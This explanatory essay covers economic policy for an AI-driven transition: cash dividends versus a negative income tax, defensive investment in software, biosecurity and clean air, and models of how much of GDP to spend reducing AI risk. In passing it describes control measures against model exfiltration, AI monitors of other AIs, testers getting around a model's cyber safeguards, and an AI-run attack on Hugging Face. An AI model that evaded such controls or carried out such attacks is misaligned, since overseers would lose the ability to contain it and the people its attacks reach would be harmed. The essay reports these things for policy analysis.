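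Which policy looks best depends on how much work people expect to disappear. Cheng and Schaal (2026), in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, argue that the debate splits between retraining and basic income because each side plans only for its own forecast. One answer is to introduce policies in sequence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts expanded unemployment insurance first, along with help for particular industries and for basic needs. It considers a basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity for unprecedented unemployment, though with less certainty. This saves money if the shock is mild, but a government would need to prepare the later steps in advance.

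### The DeepMind Institute's criteria

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility and implementation. Jacobs and Imas are economists at Google DeepMind and wrote it for the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on advanced AI. The institute's essays are not Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

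A dividend meets some of these criteria better than others. It lets people spend as they choose and turn down a bad job, but it gives them little influence over the companies that produce the income. It would protect welfare well because it reaches people whom wage insurance and shorter hours miss, although the OpenResearch trial suggests that the lift in mood may not last. Its durability depends on how it is funded. Without a boom, permit revenue could vanish, but a tax on capital would still raise some money. A dividend would be hard to fund, though easier to administer than a job guarantee.

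A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends a different form of cash payment, a negative income tax, as the foundation, with targeted industrial policy in support. The ratings come from an automated method that uses multiple software agents, so they show how well the policies fit the paper's assumptions rather than how people respond to them.

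A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and withdraws the payment as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 40 percent, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone earning $20,000 gets $4,000, and someone earning $30,000 gets nothing. A $12,000 dividend combined with a 40 percent tax on earnings would leave each of them with the same income as the negative income tax does. The negative income tax looks much cheaper in a government budget because the state doesn't pay people money and then tax it back.

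A dividend reaches people who suddenly lose their jobs even if the tax office doesn't know they have stopped earning, while a negative income tax needs up-to-date records of everyone's pay. The negative income tax also discourages work, because its withdrawal rate leaves a person only 60 cents of each extra dollar earned. Payments in the OpenResearch trial didn't shrink as recipients earned more, so its results probably understate how much less people would work under a negative income tax, or under a dividend funded by a high tax on wages.

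## What defensive investment buys and why markets supply too little

A dividend pays for what households can buy for themselves, while defensive investment would pay for protection that people need in common. Someone with $45,000 a year can put an air filter in their living room, but can't put one in every school and train or repair the software that runs the local waterworks.

### Bostrom's principle and Buterin's d/acc

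The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the underlying principle, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that stopping a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, but that governments and researchers could influence which technologies arrived first. A vaccine that is ready before an engineered virus appears can save many more lives than one that comes a year later. Bostrom therefore wanted to speed up the development of vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

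Buterin's d/acc mainly adopts the speeding-up half. He introduced it in a November 2023 essay, which Roberts (2023) covered for Fortune. A follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), expands the name to "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The first two conditions rule out some protection that might work, such as a worldwide surveillance system that might catch most terrorists but would give whoever ran it enormous power over everyone else.

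*Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes Buterin's four categories of defence. Large-scale physical defence includes fortifications and the satellite internet service Starlink, which keeps working when an attacker cuts cables. Small-scale physical defence means protection against disease, such as vaccines and clean air. Cyber defence deals with attacks that almost everyone would recognise as attacks, such as stealing a password, while information defence deals with cases where people disagree about what counts as an attack, such as misleading claims in an election.

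In his reply to the AI 2027 scenario, Buterin objects that its leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029, and a society that could do that could probably also detect and treat an engineered virus. His objection depends on progress that is gradual enough for others to keep up. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin describes the worst case as a sudden leap, after which whoever is ahead finds every further improvement first and takes over.

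Buterin has also become more open to the other half of Bostrom's principle. In 2024 he rejected slowing or pausing AI, but his 2025 essay discusses a last resort that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In his July 2026 comments on Plan A, which Mowshowitz reprints, he suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown should agree in advance on triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of these occurred, both sides would become more willing to slow down. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have ignored supposed red lines before.

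### Worth doing in either world

Buterin says he has no idea whether superintelligence will arrive around 2030 or AI will remain an ordinary technology. Plan A's restrictions would be a serious mistake in the second case. He therefore favours work he considers "clearly worth doing in both worlds": provably correct software, cryptography, secure and open hardware, protection against pandemics, secure supplies of food and other basics, better public information, and physical security that doesn't concentrate power.

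*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion, uses a similar test: a policy should cost little or bring clear benefits "even if automated AI R&D and its attendant risks prove unlikely".

Some defences pass this test more easily than others. Suppose the 100 workers in an office each lose three days a year to colds and flu, and each lost day costs the office $300. If cleaner air prevented a fifth of those absences, the office would save $18,000 a year, more than enough to pay for a filtration system costing $10,000 a year. A stockpile of masks saves nothing until there is an epidemic, so the case for it depends on how likely an epidemic is.

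Mowshowitz agrees that all of this work is good but thinks it would not be enough if superintelligence arrived. Air filters, for example, would not protect people from an AI that had taken control of the factories that make them.

### The main defences and what they cost

Public programmes already fund most of these defences, usually with modest sums.

| Programme or proposal | What it pays for | Amount |
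|---|---|---|
| US AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | Prizes for software that finds and fixes flaws | $29.5 million |
| UK Safeguarded AI | Mathematical guarantees for systems that AI controls | £59 million |
| US government's switch to new encryption, 2025–35 | Replacing encryption in federal systems, except national security systems | $7.1 billion (estimate) |
| US wastewater monitoring | Tests of sewage for viruses | About $125 million a year |
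| UK Digital Security by Design | Chips that block common attacks | £70 million, plus £117 million from industry |
| US grid resilience programme, 2022–26 | Stronger and more flexible power grids | $10.5 billion |
| Proposed budget for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government tests of AI and advice to officials | At least $84 million a year |

The last row is a recommendation by IFP, a US think tank that also wants the government to speed up defensive uses of AI.

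**Correct software.** A mathematical proof can show that a program works for every possible input, not just the ones someone tested. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that the core of an operating system does what its specification requires. The core had 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would take more than 90,000 person-years. AI could drastically reduce this work, because it can now write long proofs and a simple program can check them. Engineers would still need to get the specification right, since a program can meet a bad specification.

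Most software will have flaws for years to come, so finding and patching them remains necessary. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems too hard for ordinary computers, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A large quantum computer could solve some of them. The US standards agency NIST published three replacement encryption standards in August 2024, eight years after it began looking for candidates. By late 2025, about half of the human web traffic passing through the network company Cloudflare used the new method to set up encryption keys. Digital signatures and older devices are taking longer to switch. Delay does lasting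 harm because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

**Disease detection.** Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for viruses that no doctor has reported yet. If infections double every three and a half days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier has infected one sixteenth as many people. Current US monitoring mostly looks for known viruses. Finding an unknown one requires much more sequencing, since it makes up only a tiny part of a sample. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the monitoring programme's budget to about $25 million a year. It also ended 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus.

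**Clean air and masks.** In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air follows a simple formula:

concentration = virus released per hour / (room volume × air changes per hour)

Using filters or fresh air to raise the rate from two to eight air changes an hour therefore cuts the airborne virus by 75 percent. Germ-killing ultraviolet lamps can do more. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested a type of lamp that appears much safer for skin and eyes than older ones, and it cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98 percent. Few buildings have these lamps yet.

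*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises for the research institute RAND in which 119 participants responded to a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In such a pandemic, reusable masks with replaceable filters would protect people who have to keep working. When fitted properly, these masks reduce the airborne particles the wearer inhales by a factor of about ten. At $30 each, masks for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion.

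**Secure hardware.** Software that has been proven correct can still fail if the chip running it doesn't behave as the proof assumes. CHERI, a design the British programme supports, attaches limits to each memory reference that restrict what a program may read or change. Microsoft's security researchers estimated that CHERI would have blocked at least two thirds of the memory flaws reported to the company in 2019. Apple added a related protection to its new iPhones in 2025. Most existing devices will never have either protection, because owners would have to replace the chip.

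**Food and power.** For food and power, resilience mostly means spare capacity. Utilities wait more than two years for a large power transformer, so a city that loses several at once needs spares nearby. Switzerland makes importers store several months' supply of basic foods, fuel and medicines, which costs a little over ten francs per resident a year. Water systems also need protection. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the Foundation for American Innovation warned in July 2026 that US water systems are vulnerable to cyberattacks.

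**Reliable public information.** The social network X shows a correction under a misleading post only if users who usually disagree with each other rate the correction as helpful. This costs little, but corrections often arrive after most people have seen the post. Governments have been withdrawing from this area. The US State Department closed a centre that tracked foreign propaganda in December 2024, after Congress declined to renew the centre. Its budget was about $61 million a year.

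Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he hopes for honest AI advisers that forecast well, so voters can tell when a campaign is misleading them. He would also limit AI persuasion, for instance by having AI systems refuse to help with political advertisements. In Plan A, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to take the tests. The detectors could also help a dictator find disloyal officials. Kokotajlo prefers many independent suppliers to a ban, because a secret government project might ignore the ban and leave only the powerful with lie detectors.

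### What Plan A funds

The small fraction that Plan A spends on defensive acceleration adds to protections built into the agreement itself, some of which Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten. Under the agreement, data centres have such slow outside connections that copying out a model would take decades, guards search people for USB drives, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Equipment that lets each country check what the other's chips are doing would take one or two years to get ready, and Alexander has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

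The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* also relies on spreading AI widely, by publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This partly answers Buterin's complaint about the earlier scenario, since defenders would get better AI too. But attackers could also use it, which is one reason the plan confines AI-run industry to monitored zones. The zones are a restriction rather than a defensive investment, and they would protect people only as long as governments enforced them.

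### Why private buyers underpay

Suppose a landlord can install better ventilation for $10,000 a year. It would save the tenants $6,000 a year in sick days, and they would pay that much more in rent. It would also prevent infections among the tenants' families, customers and fellow passengers, which is worth another $20,000 a year. The total benefit to the city would be $26,000 a year, well above the cost, but the landlord would lose $4,000 a year.

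Economists call a benefit to people outside a transaction a positive externality. A good is a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for others. An early warning of an epidemic is close to a pure public good. Everyone benefits from it whether they paid or not, so each person would rather let someone else pay.

COVID-19 vaccines show how large the gap can be. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated that early capacity for three billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course. Manufacturers were charging $6 to $40. A company deciding whether to build another factory could therefore expect to receive less than 1 percent of the benefit.

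Firms also spend too little on defense because they do not bear the full cost of a disaster. A water company worth $50 million might face a 1 percent chance each year of a cyberattack that would do $1 billion of damage. An upgrade that costs $3 million a year would halve the risk. Society would save an expected $5 million a year, but the owners would save only $250,000, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. They would turn the upgrade down even if the law made the company liable for all the damage.

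Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer who opposes Plan A, doubts that missing markets are a good guide to what matters. He acknowledges externalities, but wrote in June 2026 that something nobody is willing to pay for is "probably not that important". Mowshowitz replies that a missing market is weak evidence by itself, but that if we can explain why buyers don't pay, such as when most of the benefit goes to other people, the gap suggests that outside money could do a lot of good.

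Tabarrok argues that AI companies will keep working on safety because customers want products they can control. He has a point when the buyer gets most of the benefit. The research firm Gartner, for example, expected organisations to spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. But the same customers may neglect software they all share. OpenSSL encrypted much of the web's traffic, yet the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations before researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014.

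After Heartbleed, technology companies pledged $3.9 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. Dourado (2024), in *The political economy of d/acc*, points out that private groups have often provided public goods, and suggests reducing AI risks the same way. American fire insurers, for instance, paid for the laboratory that began testing electrical products in the 1890s, because safer products meant fewer claims. Private funding works well when a few large companies bear most of the losses and have seen enough of them to know what prevention is worth. Insurers have no such record for engineered pandemics, and a large enough pandemic could bankrupt them.

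Buterin's 2025 essay also favours making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. Liability would give a company more reason to prevent damage that it could afford to pay for. For larger disasters, a government would have to require insurance, set safety standards or buy the protection itself.

### When better tools help attackers

A program that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026, better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. But before the release, the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to find ways around the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI says it then fixed these weaknesses. Also in July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported its first attack that an AI had carried out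 from start to finish.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argue that more investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and the defenders miss:

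usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | Almost certain |
| 50 percent | 25 | Almost certain |
| 90 percent | 9 | Almost certain |
| 99 percent | 1 | 63 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 10 percent |

Better tools for finding software flaws make security worse until attackers and defenders each find half of the flaws. Even defenders who find 99 percent of them will probably leave attackers a way in, which is why proofs that rule out whole classes of flaws are valuable. Early access to a new model also helps defenders, because they can fix the flaws they find with it before attackers can use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and software maintainers early access to its Mythos model for this purpose, with up to $100 million in free use.

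Finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the patch. The US has about 50,000 community water systems. If 95 percent of them installed a patch within a month, 2,500 would still be open to attack, and publishing the patch would have shown attackers where to look.

Gaps in protection matter less against disease. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and clean air prevents 75 percent of infections in the places that have it. If half of all infections would otherwise have happened in those places, each person infects about 1.9 others, and the epidemic spreads more slowly. It shrinks once that share rises above about 89 percent. Partial protection therefore saves lives, though an attacker who knew about the filters might choose a germ that spreads by touch or through food. Defenders have no comparable advantage against nuclear weapons, because a single missile that gets through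 can destroy a city.

Cryptography is harder to repair than a single program, because replacing an encryption method everywhere takes years. Suppose an AI model found a mathematical weakness in a widely used method. If the model's developer published the weakness, everyone would know what to replace, including attackers looking for a target. If the developer told only governments, other organisations would have more time to switch, but it would be harder for them to know which systems to replace first. The secret might not last, since another company's model could find the same weakness.

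The standards NIST published in 2024 could help in such a case. Researchers designed them to withstand quantum computers, but they also rely on different mathematical problems from those behind the older methods, so a weakness in an old method would not necessarily affect them. Organisations that had already switched would then have little urgent work to do.

Rushing security updates has its own risks. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that was meant to help detect new kinds of attack. By Microsoft's estimate, it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. If AI finds flaws faster, organisations will have to install more updates with less time to test them.

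A bank that receives a new patch can install it immediately or test it for a week. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 million outage, an expected cost of $200,000. If waiting a week carries a 1 percent chance of an attack that costs $5 million, the expected cost of waiting is $50,000, so the bank should test. If AI helps attackers exploit flaws faster and the chance of an attack rises to 10 percent, the expected cost of waiting is $500,000, so the bank should install the patch immediately and accept more outages. Backup systems and installing updates on a few machines first reduce the cost of both outages and attacks, but somebody has to pay for these measures before anything goes wrong.

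## How much of the new output to spend on defences

A government that collects money from AI can add another dollar to the dividend or spend it on reducing the risk of disaster. The standard economic rule is to keep spending on safety until one more dollar buys a reduction in risk worth one dollar, after which people would be better off with the cash.

### Putting a price on risk

The rule needs a dollar value for reducing the risk of death. US safety regulators use about $10 million per life, based on what people give up for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

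At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of US output (about $86,000 a person). But it is worth paying that much only for something that removes the whole risk. In practice, each further dollar usually buys less safety than the one before.

Suppose a certain amount of spending, C dollars a person, halves whatever risk remains, and the same amount again halves it again. One more dollar then removes a fraction 0.69 / C of the remaining risk, so spending should stop when:

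remaining risk × $10 million × 0.69 / C = 1

| Cost per person of halving the risk | Best total spending per person | Share of GDP, spread over ten years | Risk left, from a start of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $10,200 | 1.2 percent | 0.03 percent |
| $25,000 | $36,800 | 4.3 percent | 0.36 percent |
| $50,000 | $23,600 | 2.7 percent | 0.72 percent |
| $70,000 or more | Nothing | 0 | 1 percent |

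The best amount to spend is largest when defences work moderately well, because very effective defences need little spending and very poor ones are not worth buying. In this example, the best amount is never more than about $37,000, or 37 percent of the $100,000 at stake. Gordon and Loeb found the same 37 percent ceiling in 2002 for companies protecting their data, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to the control of AI agents and notes that the best amount is often far below the ceiling.

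### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk to human existence was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

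In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of T years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. Spending lowers the risk like this:

risk left = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^z]

Here δ₀ (delta) is the risk without any spending, φ (phi) is the part of that risk that spending can remove, z is total spending in years of GDP, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year of GDP would eliminate.

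| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ₀) | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Part that money can remove (φ) | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Fraction of that part removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger passes (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones finds that the best amount to spend on defences in the baseline is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent.

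However, the baseline result fails the spending rule. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs nearly $136,000 a person, but at $10 million a life, lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. This happens because Jones counts all ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when comparing the cost with the value of a life. Including every year's cost and leaving the rest of the model unchanged gives very different results.

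| Case | Jones's result, share of GDP per year | With every year's cost included |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent | 0 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent | 0 |
| Danger passes after 20 years | 10.2 percent | 0 |
| Baseline, plus one future generation | 29.5 percent | 4.9 percent |
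| Risk of 5 percent | – | 8.3 percent |
| Risk of 10 percent | – | 15.8 percent |

In the baseline, optimal spending falls to zero because the defences are so ineffective. Spending a year of GDP, $86,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. With defences this weak, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

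According to Jones, it is best to spend nothing when ξ × T × the value of the removable risk, in years of GDP, is below 1. Including the full cost removes T from this condition, so spending nothing is best far more often. Only about 15 percent of the simulations would then justify any spending, or about half if the risk can be as high as 10 percent.

The corrected model still supports very large budgets for anyone who accepts the surveyed researchers' median estimates. If the risk is 1 percent, the case for such budgets depends on finding defences much better than the ones Jones assumes. Some probably exist, since people would buy cheap defences such as masks and air filters before spending a year of GDP on the average one.

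In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the risk is near the bottom of the range of expert estimates. This willingness to pay is an upper limit that assumes complete safety, so defences that might fail would justify less spending.

### Trading growth against extinction

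Jones had asked a different question in a 2024 paper, "The AI Dilemma": if AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone once, how large a risk should people accept? The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives three results:

| Assumption | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit | 33 percent |
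| Each doubling adds much less than the one before | 2 percent or less |
| The same, but AI also halves death rates | About 25 percent |

In the second case, people who already live well gain little from more goods but would lose everything if they died. The third case differs because AI offers more years of life, so people can accept a risk of dying from AI in return for a lower risk of dying from other causes. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds to the model the option to pause and work on safety first, as well as growth from other sources. This growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people would get richer even without the AI.

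Extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, which also explains why richer societies should spend a larger share of income on safety. If a life with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth about 4.5 times average annual US consumption per person. Suppose consumption rises tenfold. If each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, a year of life becomes worth 6.8 times the new, higher consumption. Jones's spending model instead assumes that an extra dollar is worth only a hundredth as much to someone ten times richer. Under that assumption, a year of life becomes worth 54 times the new consumption, and people would pay twelve times as large a share of their income for the same reduction in risk.

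A defence that is too expensive today could therefore be worth buying during an AI boom. In the baseline above, the first dollar buys 40 cents' worth of safety. If incomes had already risen tenfold and the first dollar still had the same effect, it would buy almost $50 worth of safety.

### Whether faster growth can be safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper on growth and existential risk describes a "time of perils", in which people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to pay for adequate protection. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress across the board can lower the total risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and get rich sooner, which makes them willing to sacrifice more for safety. The annual risk may rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists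 call a Kuznets curve.

Suppose the world faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until it completes its defences, which would take 20 years at today's pace. The total risk is about 18 percent. Doubling the pace shortens the wait to ten years. If the annual risk rises to 1.5 percent as a result, the total falls to 14 percent, but if it rises to 3 percent, the total is 26 percent.

According to the abstract of the latest version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is a reason not to stop all progress, since dangerous technologies already exist, but it doesn't show that 85 percent growth is safer than 10 percent. In his original paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research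 soon runs into diminishing returns.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes two kinds of danger that respond differently to the speed of AI progress. The first grows with every month that people use a dangerous system, so getting past that stage sooner reduces it. The second comes from each step up in capability. Going faster does not reduce this danger, but going slower can, because it gives safety researchers more time before each step.

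The Kuznets curve also depends on richer societies choosing more safety. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Jones makes a similar point about AI companies in an interview with Gilson (2026). Each company reasons that slowing down won't prevent a disaster if the others continue, so it may as well stay in the race. Under this kind of competition, extra wealth can fund a faster race as easily as better defences.

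### A small share of a vast output

If Plan A's defensive share were 1 percent of permit fees, it would come to at least $120 billion in 2032, or between 0.1 and 0.25 percent of GDP. Each adult would give up roughly $450 of a $45,000 dividend. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 22,000. The required reduction would be smaller for people whose incomes had risen a lot.

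By this test, Plan A's defensive budget looks too small. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan. At that level of risk, the corrected version of Jones's model would justify spending about a fifth of GDP every year for ten years, even if the defences were weak. The budget could be smaller if money is no longer what limits safety, but the authors would have to show that something else does.

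Time probably limits how much extra money can achieve. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years whatever its budget, and inspectors from rival countries need time to learn to trust each other's equipment. The supply of skilled people is another limit. If 1,000 specialists work on a problem for $300,000 each, raising the budget from $300 million to $3 billion mostly raises their pay until universities or companies have trained more. In Plan A, AI does most work by 2035, so a shortage of researchers might not last, but the most dangerous years could come before then.

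Timing is also a problem, because the dividend and the permit fees begin in 2032, while work on defences has to start years earlier. Gan finds that safety research is worth more early on, because what researchers learn then reduces every later risk. A government could borrow against future permit fees, but lenders would want high interest during a boom, and the fees might never arrive.

An AI company's safety research also needs computing power that the company could otherwise sell. Gan models a company that starts with 5 percent of its compute in safety research, 50 percent in building better models and 45 percent in serving customers. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI, moving compute from customers to safety cuts that chance to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18-month transition. If the chance starts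 at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These percentages come from assumptions rather than measurements, but they suggest that reserving compute may matter more than adding to a research budget.

### What a rule costs

Some of the largest reductions in risk may come from restrictions instead of spending. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A, compared with 25 percent if companies keep racing with at least 1 percent of resources going to safety. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, but his ranking implies that the agreement to slow down reduces the risk much more than the safety budget does.

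A slowdown has an economic cost, even though no treasury pays for it. The 4 percent of GDP that Jones compares with AI spending was mostly output lost because people stayed at home. Counted the same way, Plan A's largest contribution to safety is the growth it gives up. If output would otherwise grow by 150 percent a year, the lost output is far greater than any share of the permit fees.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that money and time would be enough. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people working with AI on safety would probably reach wrong answers, and he prefers to stop development altogether. If he is right, more safety research has little effect on the risk, and under the spending rule, some of its funding should go to enforcement instead.

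### Deciding without reliable numbers

Nobody has measured the chance that AI will kill everyone, and nobody knows how much of that risk a given budget would remove. The surveyed researchers gave opinions. Jones's 50 percent values for φ and ξ are also guesses, and changing such numbers can lower his result from 16 percent of GDP to zero.

One way around this is to ask how much a programme would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. In his slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that is $1 trillion, the value of 100,000 lives at $10 million each. To be worth that, the programme would have to cut the risk of all Americans dying by 0.03 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would need to believe that the money could remove a thirty-third of it. That is more than twice as effective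 as Jones assumes in his baseline, but it is a reasonable hope for the best defences.

The test is easier for defences against familiar dangers. Reusable masks for essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, the value of 150 lives at $10 million each. If there were only a 1 percent chance of a severe pandemic while the masks remained usable, they would have to save 15,000 people in that pandemic to justify their cost. For comparison, COVID-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans. Engineers can also measure how well a mask works, but no experiment can show how much a paper on AI safety has lowered the risk of extinction.

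These calculations count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider such analysis a better basis for democratic policy than the value of all future generations, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people now.

### What governments and companies spend now

In 2024, Congress gave about $2.8 billion to the three main US programmes that develop, buy and store vaccines, drugs and equipment for health emergencies. If a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 struck once a century, it would kill an average of 13,000 Americans a year. Valuing each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $130 billion a year, and Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on spending would be about $48 billion. The programmes' funding equals 2 percent of the expected loss, which doesn't include any extra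 danger from engineered viruses. Funding would still be below the ceiling if the estimate used a lower value for the lives of older people, who made up most of those killed by COVID-19.

The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that pandemic preparedness worldwide needed about $31 billion a year, and that international funding fell about $10 billion short.

Spending on AI safety is smaller and harder to count. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Growiec and Prettner put total spending on AI safety research at close to zero percent of world GDP, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budget. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims that Jones's recommendations are more than a thousand times actual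 spending. The post's lower target for the US is $290 billion a year, which would put actual spending below $290 million. A total that small probably leaves out most of the work inside AI companies, which do not publish comparable safety budgets.

Companies have promised more. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, without saying how much would go to each or by when. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team doing that work less than a year later.

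## Whether governments would keep sharing the gains

Nobody outside OpenAI could make the company keep its pledge on computing power. A citizen's dividend has a similar weakness, because a later government can cut or cancel it. Today people can resist such a cut by voting, striking and, as a last resort, revolting. If the economy no longer needed their work, some of these defences would weaken just as people came to depend on the payment.

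### Why states might stop sharing

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, as taxpayers and employees, and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting.

A government funded by taxes on workers earns more when those workers are healthy and well educated, so schools and hospitals partly pay for themselves. If machines do the work, tax revenue comes from AI companies and the firms that use them, and spending on people no longer raises it. Drago and Laine point out that parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have lost its financial reason to fund schools. People without pay would also lose their bargaining power, since nobody would compete for their work. The government could then spend less on them with little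 loss to itself.

Tax revenue from workers can't be the whole reason governments support their citizens, because governments also pay pensions to people who have stopped working. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to grow old. Whether governments would keep sharing the gains therefore depends mainly on whether people without jobs would keep their political power.

In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson suggested how people in Europe gained that power. Riots and strikes in the nineteenth century frightened the elites, but only for a while. The elites could promise to share their wealth, but everyone knew they would be tempted to stop once the crowds went home. Giving people the vote made the promise believable, because they could then defend the payments themselves. By this reasoning, people should distrust a dividend that politicians offer during a wave of AI layoffs,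 unless it gives them some lasting control over the money.

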